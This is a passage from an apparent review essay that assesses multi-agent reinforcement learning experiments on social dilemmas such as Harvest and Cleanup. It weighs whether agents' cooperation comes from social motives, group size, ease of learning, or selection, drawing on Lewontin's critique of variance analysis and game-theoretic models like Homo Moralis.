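All three versions beat the selfish agents in both games. Each version did better than inequity aversion in one game and worse in the other, so Jaques and colleagues are only partly right that influence surpassed the earlier results for inequity aversion. The figures come from the best settings that the researchers found for each method, averaged over five runs.

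Like Hughes and colleagues, they also excluded the occasional runs of Harvest in which one agent failed to learn to pick apples. The group earned a very high total in those runs because one fewer agent was harvesting. Excluding them was reasonable, since the groups had not learned restraint. The high totals also show how easily the effect of a change in the effective number of players can be mistaken for the effect of a motive.

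### Later tests of the influence reward

Independent support for these results is limited. In their 2025 paper on reputation, Hughes and colleagues list influence among the motives that have produced cooperation in Cleanup, but they cite the original experiment rather than a replication. Edward Hughes was also an author of that experiment.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, comes closer to an independent test. It combined a reward for curiosity with one for empowerment, the broader family of motives that includes influence, and compared several types of agents with and without intrinsic rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards made a significant difference. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that Jaques and colleagues had not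 used, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest.

The thesis is weak evidence against the influence reward because its results apply only to agents with untuned learning settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues had searched for good settings for every method they compared. Still, the failure suggests that adding the motive is not enough by itself and that the benefit may depend on the algorithm and careful tuning.

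Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, made a more basic objection: the original influence reward ignores the quality of the influence. They proposed rewarding an agent for helping its teammates get closer to their own goals. In a task where two agents must push a heavy box together, teams using their method scored about 147 on average, against 87 with the original reward. In another task, where both agents must enter the same room, teams using their method succeeded 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent with the original reward.

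These results favour a motive that takes the other agents' success into account, but they come from the inventors of the rival method. The tasks also involved no conflict of interest, since both agents benefited when the box moved and both needed to reach the room. They therefore tested whether influence helps willing partners coordinate. More recently, *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) used a reward based partly on influence to encourage groups of agents to explore.

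## Separating motives from surroundings and from ease of learning

An experiment that changes only the agents' motives, or only their surroundings, cannot show how much concern for others agents need to cooperate in a given environment. To measure this, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level of games with thousands of steps. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate.

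### How much concern seven harvesters need

Nobody can calculate the level for such games, so Willis and colleagues searched for it by training agents. They used two seven-player games related to Harvest and Cleanup, called Commons Harvest and Clean Up, from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Each run began with one selfish agent learning alone, and the researchers added other selfish agents one at a time until the game was full. They then made the agents share their rewards, a little at first and then more, and trained them for 9,000 episodes at each stage. They ran the whole procedure five times, each with a different random seed.

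Starting with selfish agents made the test harder on purpose. If agents that have already learned to overharvest stop doing so at some level of sharing, restraint is probably the only stable outcome at that level.

The researchers had no independent standard of full cooperation, so they used the highest average group total that any level of sharing produced. The self-interest level is the largest share an agent can keep without the group's total being statistically worse than that standard. The table shows the results near this level.

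| Share of own reward kept | Worth of another's reward, compared with one's own | Total in Commons Harvest | Total in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 20% | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 40% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 60% | 524 | 4,289 |

The second column shows how much concern for others each share implies. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward gives away 0.71, or about 0.12 to each of the six others. It receives the same fraction of what each of them earns, so another agent's apple is worth about 40 per cent as much to it as its own. In Commons Harvest, 33 per cent was too little and 40 per cent was enough, which puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the level lies between 0.25 and 0.29, so the agents needed to value another's reward at between 40 and 50 per cent of their own. Agents in both games could therefore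 still value their own apples about twice as much as another agent's.

In recordings of Clean Up from before the agents shared rewards, three of the seven cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time, picking no apples but earning a share of the reward from everyone else's.

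The difference between the two games is less certain than the ranges suggest. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have had the same level. Five runs is also a small sample, especially where results vary widely between runs. In Commons Harvest at a share of 0.46, the mean was 208 and the standard deviation was 231, so some groups had probably recovered while others had not. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that more runs or longer training might shift the estimates.

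The agents' history also mattered. When the researchers put agents that had only played alone straight into the full game, the agents failed to cooperate without sharing but succeeded, though slowly, with slightly less sharing than the estimated level requires. The estimate is therefore closer to the concern needed to stop a group that is already overharvesting than to the concern needed to keep a new group from starting.

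### What the number of players changes

While the agents were still selfish, groups of two to four kept Commons Harvest productive in all five runs. Groups of five to seven, with the same selfish motive, ate everything, and nothing grew back.

Willis and colleagues explain that whoever picks an apple gets all of it, while everyone shares the later loss. Suppose that picking one apple from a thin patch leaves the group with 4.5 fewer apples later (an invented figure), which the players would have shared equally. With four players, the picker's share of the loss is about 1.13 apples, more than the one gained, so even a selfish agent should leave the apple alone. With five players the share is 0.9, and with seven about 0.64, so a selfish agent should pick it.

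In this example, an agent in a group of seven would hold back if it valued each neighbour's reward at just over 9 per cent of its own. The measured threshold is about four times as high. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes an apple left on the tree will survive. When neighbours overharvest, one of them soon takes it, so sparing it achieves little. The agents may also find restraint hard to learn, even when it is worthwhile.

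Adding players can also change how many apples are available to each one. In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players, and adding players caused no collapse. They describe no such adjustment for Commons Harvest, where each extra player presumably left fewer apples for the rest. The collapse in Commons Harvest could therefore come from more competitors, scarcity, or both.

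Larger groups may also learn more slowly. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a donation game, in which a player can give up 0.3 so that another player gains 0.5. The populations had 10, 30 or 60 agents, and episodes were longer in the larger ones so that each pair still met about five times. After the same number of training steps, the larger populations cooperated less. The payoffs were the same in every population, which suggests that cooperation was harder to learn in the larger ones. The difference could also arise because information about an agent's reputation has to spread further in a large network.

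### Agents that miss what would pay

The third game Willis and colleagues tested, Externality Mushrooms, separates failure to learn from the other two causes. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives its eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater, and an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

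Willis and colleagues found that a selfish agent is generally better off cooperating in this game, although it looks like a social dilemma in which selfish agents should eat red mushrooms. An agent that eats green mushrooms causes more of them to grow, and it gains again whenever another agent eats one. Selfish agents that started directly in the five-player game nevertheless harmed themselves by eating almost only red ones. Willis and colleagues found that the benefit of cooperating arrives so much later that the learning algorithm failed to connect it with the choice.

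Agents did discover the benefit when other players were added gradually. A green mushroom gives the eater 2 when it plays alone, 1 when there are two players and 0.67 when there are three. The agents therefore learned to eat green while it was immediately advantageous, and they kept doing so in the full game. They had the same selfish motive as the agents that ate red and ended up in the same five-player environment, so only the course of training differed.

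Sharing rewards made these agents' results slightly worse, but it might well have helped the agents that ate red, because a green mushroom gives the group 2 at once and a red one gives it only 1. An experimenter who compared only the red-eating agents with and without shared rewards would then have seen a social motive produce cooperation, and might have blamed selfishness for the earlier failure. That failure happened because the selfish agents had not learned what was good for them.

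The same mistake can arise when observers infer motives from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how much agents care about each other, assuming that each acts nearly optimally for its own reward. That assumption fails for the agents that ate red, because a selfish agent would have done better by eating green. An observer who relied on the assumption could conclude that these agents disliked helping others, when in fact they were indifferent.

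### Early warnings and changed payoffs

An intrinsic reward can therefore produce restraint in two ways. It may change which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole game, as it did in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It may also help an agent find behaviour that is already rewarding, by giving it feedback soon enough to learn from.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality to test whether timing mattered, guilt no longer improved the group's reward in Cleanup, and envy no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest. They describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". An agent that overeats may not be affected by the loss of the orchard until hundreds of steps later, but it feels guilt or is fined by an envious neighbour almost at once.

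The result fits the credit-assignment explanation but does not rule out the other one, because discounting also shrinks a delayed penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away shrinks to 37 per cent of its value. Hughes and colleagues' calculation for guilt in large groups also combines the two explanations. They call the effect an improvement in credit assignment, but it also changes short-term payoffs.

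In a fairer test, the experimenter would enlarge the delayed penalty to offset the discounting, multiplying it by about 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps. The discounted penalty would then be as large as before, so if restraint still disappeared, the cause would be the timing.

An experimenter could also give selfish agents earlier feedback without changing what pays. As Wei and colleagues note, researchers have proved that only a small class of added rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A well-known example adds

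γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the game moves from state s to state s′. Φ is a score for each state, and γ is the discount factor. When one adds up these extra rewards over an episode, everything cancels except the scores of the first and last states. If the last state always scores zero, the total is the same whatever the agent does. In an orchard, Φ could be the number of apples still on the trees, so that an agent sees its score drop as soon as it strips a patch. If selfish agents then learned restraint, it must already have been in their interest. If they kept overharvesting, the more likely problem would be that restraint did not pay, although they might still have failed to learn for some other reason.

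Another useful test would be to train agents with a social motive, then remove the motive and continue training. The agents should keep showing restraint if the motive only helped them discover that restraint was profitable, but gradually abandon it if the motive was what made it worthwhile.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) comes close to separating the two explanations. Its agents cannot see each other's rewards. Each learns to predict its own reward, then estimates how well another agent is doing by predicting what it would itself have earned in that agent's place. One version of the method adds a social term based on these estimates to the agent's reward. The other leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates only to set how strongly training reinforces each action.

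Inequity aversion worked best as part of the reward, combined with an estimate of what each agent would earn later. Without that estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although it will soon have apples to eat. Simple benevolence worked better when it affected only the reinforcement of actions. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

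This still does not isolate credit assignment. Reinforcing an action because it helps somebody else pushes the agent towards helping, even if its official reward remains selfish. The second method therefore changes the agent's aims in practice, and a definition of motive based only on the reward formula would leave out that change.

### What "mainly" can mean

When several causes act together, it may not make sense to ask whether restraint comes mainly from motives or surroundings. The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, criticised the same kind of question about genes and environment. In his example, if two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

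Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, estimates how much of the variation in a population goes with each cause. Lewontin pointed out that this estimate depends on which genes and environments the population contains, so the method only seems to avoid the problem. A trait can vary entirely because of genetic differences in one population and still change greatly in a new environment.

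The figures from Commons Harvest show how serious this problem is. Suppose an orchard scores 1 if it survives and 0 if the agents ruin it. Selfish agents score 1 in groups of two to four and 0 in groups of five to seven. Groups of seven score 1 again if each agent values another's reward at 40 per cent of its own. Assume that smaller groups with this concern would also score 1, which is likely, though Willis and colleagues did not report testing it. Comparing selfish agents with these more caring ones would then give the following results, depending on the group sizes included.

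| Group sizes | Variation due to motive | Variation due to group size | Variation due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 and 7 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 and 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The game and the agents are the same in every row, so an experimenter could conclude that restraint depends mainly on motives, or that motives matter least, depending on the group sizes chosen. The range of motives tested also affects the conclusion. In groups of seven, an experimenter who stopped at a concern of 20 per cent would have found an average total of 208 and missed the rise to 540 at 40 per cent. Likewise, a social motive could hardly have reduced fighting in Gathering when apples were so plentiful that selfish agents rarely fired.

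According to Lewontin, the shares apply beyond one population only if each cause adds the same amount whatever the level of the other. Commons Harvest is far from meeting this condition, because concern for others rescues a group of seven but makes no difference to a group of four.

It is sometimes meaningful to ask which cause matters more. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that nobody can divide the credit between causes in a single case, but argues that one cause may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. For learning agents, such a claim would have to name the population. Group size could explain most of the variation among a particular set of fisheries, but this would not show that it matters more than motives in general.

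Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from the measurable factors behind them. The table has the same weakness, because "group size" could mean the number of competitors or the apples available to each, and these would need different remedies.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of causes. For an orchard, it would show whether the apples survive at each group size and each level of concern for others. A designer could use this table, but not a percentage, to work out whether a group of seven needs fewer members or kinder ones.

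### Varying both causes together

Filling in the table requires experiments that vary motives and surroundings together. Willis and colleagues suggest making resources scarcer or adding a way to punish, then measuring how the self-interest level changes, but they leave this to future work.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the tools for separating motives from surroundings and from ease of learning. The software contains nine social-dilemma environments and runs at least 50 times faster than the standard Melting Pot training programs, which makes large experiments more practical. Guo, Shi and colleagues also trained agents under several levels of reward sharing, from complete selfishness to a common reward. At the levels in between, agents valued another agent's reward at a quarter, a half or three quarters of their own.

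This design varies both causes, but the environments differ in too many ways. In Coop Mining, for instance, agents must dig for gold together, while in Commons Harvest they must leave apples unpicked. If one environment needed more sharing than the other, it would be unclear whether the reason was scarcity, the number of players or the difficulty of the task. A clearer experiment would use one game and, at each level of sharing, change only how fast the apples grow back.

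In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) varied motives and information in the same game. In each training episode, he put the agents into random groups whose members shared random fractions of their rewards. Each agent received only a noisy report of who shared with whom, and some reports were noisier than others. Baker expected that an agent unsure whether its partner shared rewards with it would learn to watch and respond to the partner's behaviour. He then tested the agents in the original game, where each kept all of its own reward and knew that the others did too.

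In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0, lasting ten rounds on average, agents with ordinary selfish training always defected. They could have sustained cooperation by reciprocating, even as selfish players. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, steady cooperation earns 20 on average, while steady defection earns only 4, all in the first round. Baker's agents learned to reciprocate, cooperating with each other and defecting more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

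To learn reciprocity, the agents had to be unsure in different ways. When Baker gave them all the same noisy reports, they returned to constant defection. When their reports differed but were equally reliable, they learned to cooperate but often let a persistent defector exploit them. Baker also varied the kind of sharing and the amount of uncertainty together. Reciprocity appeared sooner with looser sharing and more uncertainty, and never appeared when group members shared equally and had no uncertainty. This is an interaction in Lewontin's sense, because the effect of a motive depended on what the agents knew.

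In this experiment, uncertainty about others' intentions helped agents learn to cooperate, whereas realists usually treat it as a cause of conflict. But the agents had unusually good reasons for optimism. Baker's method of forming groups put two players on the same side in about half of their training episodes. Agents could also be exploited once or twice without much harm while they learned about a partner. In Harvest and Cleanup, uncertainty was unimportant, and random reward sharing was enough to produce cooperation.

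Baker's most warlike game, Oasis, includes death and alliances, which Gathering lacks. Three agents earn 1 for every step they stay alive and lose 100 when they die, although they return after 100 steps. They can attack each other, and there is only enough food for two. Agents with ordinary selfish training all died about equally often. Baker's agents died less often and earned more, but in some versions one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept the third away from the food. When Baker assigned two agents to a permanent team, they controlled the food more reliably, so he attributed the weaker alliances to a failure to learn rather than to the environment.

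## Whether social motives survive exploitation and selection

In most of the experiments with social motives, every agent in the group had the same motive. A structural realist would expect these motives to fare worse when selfish agents can exploit kind ones, and worse still when success determines which agents continue. Exploitation and selection should be considered separately because a kind agent can earn less than its neighbours indefinitely if nothing removes it.

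### Why guilty agents are easy to exploit

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt produced cooperation only when all or most of the group had the motive. This is because guilt has no effect on an agent that has fallen behind. Suppose one guilty agent joins four selfish ones in Cleanup. If it cleans the river, apples grow and the other four eat them. The guilty agent is now behind, so its guilt penalty is zero and it has no more reason to clean than they do. Guilt can get an agent to clean only if the agents eating the apples have it too.

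Envy is less open to exploitation, since one envious agent could police four selfish neighbours, although it had to pay for every fine.

Altruism, like guilt, can leave an agent open to exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, a player that keeps less than 3/4 of its reward cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can defect without retaliation. In repeated play, the selfish partner gets 4 each round and the altruist gets 0. An altruist that looked further ahead might stop cooperating for a few rounds to teach its partner to cooperate, but it would have to learn that strategy, because concern for the partner doesn't supply it.

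### Populations with a range of motives

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that differed in how they weighed their own reward against the rewards of others. Psychologists call this weighting a person's social value orientation. The researchers expressed it as an angle. At any moment, the reward angle of an agent is

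θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that earns as much as the others do on average has an angle of 45°. If it earns 1 while they average 3, the angle is about 72°, and if it earns nothing while they earn something, the angle is 90°. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and it learns from

U = r − w·|θ* − θ|

where r is its reward from the game and w sets the strength of the motive. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with a target of 45° wants equal shares, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything. The angle depends only on how the agents share the reward and not on how much there is, so a preference for equal shares, like guilt, does nothing to stop agents that all overeat at the same speed.

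McKee and colleagues used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. A patch dies when an agent eats its last apple, but otherwise recovers. For each episode, the program drew five agents from a population of 30, so an agent could not rely on having the same neighbours. In each game, 12 populations were uniform, four each at targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. For another 80, the researchers sampled the agents' targets from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75°.

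The table gives the average total reward and the equality score, which is 1 when everybody earns the same.

| Population | Total in HarvestPatch | Equality | Total in Cleanup | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
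| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Each wanted to earn less than the others, which is impossible for all five. Most of them did the work and earned little, while a few specialised in eating the apples, against their preference. The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this problem because some of their members were more willing to eat than others.

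McKee and colleagues compared the reward of the median agent, which reflects both the size of the harvest and its distribution. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in the uniform ones (t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2 (t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020). They conclude that diverse motives help.

The comparison overstates the benefit of diversity. Two thirds of the uniform populations had a target of 0° or 45°, and populations with those targets did badly in both games. None had a target of 60° or 75°. The mixed populations may therefore have done well because many of their members were generous without being completely selfless. The only average target that both kinds of population shared was 45°, and at that average the mixed populations did little better. Comparing the mixed populations with each other provides better evidence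 for diversity. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median reward when the average target was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind (p = 0.30).

McKee and colleagues also examined one successful mixed population for each game. Agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents and cleaned more waste. They also tended to go to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out. But for each extra degree in an agent's target, its actual reward angle rose by about 1.5° in HarvestPatch and 2.1° in Cleanup, so the more generous agents received smaller shares than their neighbours. The researchers fixed each agent's target for the whole of training, so these losses did not make generous agents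 less common. If they had copied the agents that earned most, the less generous ones would have spread.

### A selfish learner among fixed partners

A follow-up tested what a selfish agent learns to do when it meets partners with different motives. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, first trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. This time the angle θ set the weights in a simple sum:

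own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

The agent at −15° was slightly spiteful. The researchers then stopped these agents from learning and trained a selfish newcomer against them in two-player games. In these games, the players walk around collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection, before they meet. The mixture each player is carrying determines the payoffs.

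In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with the cooperators and usually to defect against the defectors. A newcomer trained against selfish partners defected. This agrees with Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that one generous partner can lead a selfish player to hunt the stag. In Chicken, the newcomer learned to yield to aggressive partners and take advantage of generous ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected.

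The payoffs explain the last result. This Prisoner's Dilemma had R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ, or tan θ > 2/3, which requires an angle above about 34°. Cooperating with a defector is better above about 14°. The agents at 60° and 75° therefore had no reason to defect against anyone, and the agents at −15° and 0° had no immediate reason to cooperate. As Madhushani and colleagues point out, none of the agents adjusted its behaviour to its partner's, so a selfish agent's best response was always to defect.

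This experience also did little to prepare newcomers for new partners. Madhushani and colleagues tested them with unfamiliar players, including some that reciprocate. On a scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, newcomers that had trained with partners with a range of motives scored 0.876 in the Stag Hunt and 0.738 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Those that had trained with selfish partners scored 0.856 and 0.777. The differences are small and come from three random seeds, so they show at most that generous partners do not automatically teach a selfish agent to cooperate.

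### Moral agents that choose their exploiters

Kind agents might protect themselves by refusing to deal with defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave a population of 16 agents this option. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, with T = 4.

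The study used nine types of agent. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs, utilitarian agents from the sum of both players' payoffs, and equality agents from how equal the payoffs were. Kind agents learned from a reward of 5 whenever they cooperated. Deontological agents, which followed a rule, lost 5 if they defected against a partner that had cooperated last time. The other four types had roughly the opposite motives, such as a reward for every defection. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type, and the researchers ran each of the nine populations 20 times.

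By the end, about 70 per cent of agents were cooperating in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, and about 60 per cent in those with a deontological majority. The prosocial agents generally earned less in the game than the selfish and antisocial ones, and the deontological agents earned the least.

The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost always, but they also learned to choose the most aggressive partners available. Their rule forbade only defecting against a cooperator. An agent that always picks a defector can never break this rule, even when it acts at random, as these agents did 5 per cent of the time. The aggressive agents defected against them and earned especially large payoffs. The deontological agents entered these games only because of their own motive.

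Tennant and colleagues note that in earlier work with only selfish agents, letting agents choose their partners encouraged cooperation, because agents wanted to be picked. This effect depends on agents avoiding defectors. When half of the population prefers defectors, partner choice rewards defection. Whether partner choice protects cooperators therefore depends on the choosers' motives.

The selfish agents mostly defected, whichever type of agent was in the majority. The clearest exception was the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. An equality agent gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, and a lower one only when the two players' actions differ. A likely explanation is that equality agents tend to match the action they expect from their partner, which makes them hard to exploit. In the population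 with a utilitarian majority, where the utilitarian agents had good reason to cooperate whatever their partner did, the selfish agent's cooperation fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training.

### What selection does to a kind population

None of these experiments removed the agents that earned less, whereas Waltz thought competition removes states that neglect their own preservation. Such selection is the realist's main reason to doubt that kind motives can last, and simple arithmetic supports that doubt.

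Let x be the share of players in a large population who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with everyone else always defecting. If players meet at random, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 4x + (1 − x) = 3x + 1, which is 1 more. When 90 per cent cooperate, cooperators earn 2.7 and defectors 3.7. If the players who earn most leave the most copies, defectors take over and everyone ends up earning 1, although each would have earned 3 if all had cooperated.

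The argument works less well in the Stag Hunt. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, if a share x of players hold back, they earn 4x each, and players who attack earn 3x + (1 − x) = 2x + 1. Holding back earns more whenever more than half of the population does it, so selection then removes the attackers. This is awkward for realists, because the Stag Hunt is the purest form of the security dilemma, and their argument from selection depends on greed, which actors who want only safety lack. A realist can reply that a population that starts out fearful stays that way, since attacking earns more whenever fewer than half hold back. Rivals over territory or food also usually have something to gain from attacking.

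### Motives that evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let a social motive evolve by selection in a population of 50 agents playing Cleanup and Harvest, rather than choosing it by hand.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a much smaller reward network with two hidden units. The reward network took in the recent rewards of all five players and calculated an intrinsic reward, which the program added to what the agent earned from the game. Recent rewards faded by 2.5 per cent at each step, so an apple counted half as much after about 27 steps. Depending on the reward network's weights, another player's success could increase the agent's reward, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

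Training combined fast learning with slower evolution. Groups of five agents played episodes of 1,000 steps in 500 parallel games, and their policies learned from the combined reward while the reward networks stayed fixed. An agent could enter evolution only after it had played 4 million steps. Agents with a higher running average score then passed on their weights, with small random changes to the reward networks. The score counted only apples and fines, so a kind motive could not spread just by giving an agent a large intrinsic reward. It had to lead to more apples for the agent or agents whose score was used in selection.

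In the simplest arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, the program matched agents at random, and an agent's own score decided whether its motive spread. In a second arrangement, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. It measured cooperation in Cleanup by how many steps an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by whether the agent had earned less than the group average.

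The third arrangement went back to random matching but gave all five players in a group the same reward network. Each player still had its own policy network, and the program still selected policies by individual score. The reward networks formed a separate population, from which the program selected by the group's total score.

| Reward network | Matching | Score that selects the motive | Cleanup | Harvest |
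|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | 0 | 400 |
| None | Similar agents together | – | 0 | 400 |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own | No better than 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One per agent | Similar agents together | The agent's own | Very high | Very high |
| One per group | Random | The group's total | Very high | Very high |

Agents in Harvest earn a total of 400 if they all pick apples as fast as they can. Wang and colleagues report that the shared reward networks did as well as both matching similar agents and the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

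The first four rows show that agents did well only when they could develop a social motive and cooperators were matched with each other. Matching achieved nothing when agents had no way to develop a social motive. The capacity for a social motive achieved little when agents met at random, and Wang and colleagues say that the reward networks then tended to evolve selfishly.

Grouping cooperators together lets an agent that cleans the river benefit from the others' cleaning, which can raise its own score. Sharing a reward network works even more directly, because it gives all five players the same motive, so different motives never compete within a game. A selfish reward network cannot benefit from generous players, because every player in its game is selfish too.

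The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents apparently needed only to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two hidden units had large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents needed a more complex motive that also kept others from taking too much. This fits the earlier experiments, in which guilt worked best in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

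They also tried reward networks that used the rewards each player expected to earn instead of those it had recently earned. These networks generally did worse and were less stable, probably because agents must first learn to make good predictions. In Harvest, the networks also led to more fining.

Social motives did not evolve to any useful extent under random matching and selection by individual score, the conditions closest to the competition that realists describe. The two successful arrangements are features of the environment, and Wang and colleagues imposed both. The program measured agents' behaviour and sorted them, so they did not have to find trustworthy partners themselves. Agents could not fake the measurement by seeming cooperative, although in Harvest it would have counted a clumsy agent that earned little as generous. With shared reward networks, no agent could keep its own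 policy and switch to a more selfish motive. The experiment shows how social motives can arise under favourable conditions, but it did not test whether they survive an invasion.

### When kindness is stable in theory

Economists have studied the same problem with simpler models. In the approach introduced by Güth and Yaari, a player's preferences determine what it does, but its material payoff determines how many copies of it are in the next generation. A generous preference can survive if it leads to good material payoffs.

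One way a social motive can survive is if others can see it. Suppose some players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate only with each other, and everybody can recognise them. They earn 3 with each other and 1 with selfish players. Selfish players earn 1 with everyone, so the conditional cooperators spread even when they are rare. They lose this advantage if nobody can see anyone's preferences.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalized this point. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which roughly means players get as much as the game allows. When they can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the underlying material game. Only mutual defection can then be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual restraint can still be stable in the Stag Hunt. Hidden motives therefore threaten kindness mainly where a player can profit from exploiting others,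 as in the arithmetic above.

The other way is for similar players to meet more often than chance would allow. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that partly moral preferences can then be stable even if they are private. A player with such preferences values doing x, when its partner does y, at

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the player's material payoff. The second term is what the player would get if its partner did the same as it does, so κ is the weight the player puts on doing what would be right if everyone did it. At κ = 0 the player is selfish.

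In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting against one is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3κ, and defecting against one is worth 1. In both cases, the player prefers to cooperate when κ is above 1/3.

Suppose a rare type of player meets its own type with probability σ and otherwise meets the common type. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3σ, while the defectors earn about 1, so cooperation spreads when σ is above 1/3, the same threshold as before. A player that acts as if its partner will do the same is partly right when its partner tends to be of the same type. Alger and Weibull found that the degree to which players are matched with their own type determines the stable weight on morality.

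Under random matching, σ = 0 and selfishness is the stable preference, which agrees with the failure of individual reward networks there. A shared reward network is like σ = 1, since every player an agent meets has the same motive. The comparison is loose, because Wang and colleagues studied five players over many steps and their agents did not necessarily reach an equilibrium.

A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can randomise their choices or coordinate on different roles. When players can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which a player cares about its partner's payoff.

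The two motives lead to the same choice in this Prisoner's Dilemma, where an altruist also cooperates if it values its partner's payoff at more than 1/3 of its own. They can lead to different choices when a job needs only one agent. Suppose two agents share a river that one of them can keep clean alone. An altruist whose partner is already cleaning can pick apples for them both. An agent concerned only with what would happen if both did the same would also clean, because the river would be dirty if neither did. Under both kinds of theory, kindness still needs some special matching of players to survive where exploitation is advantageous.

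### Evolving rewards where agents can die

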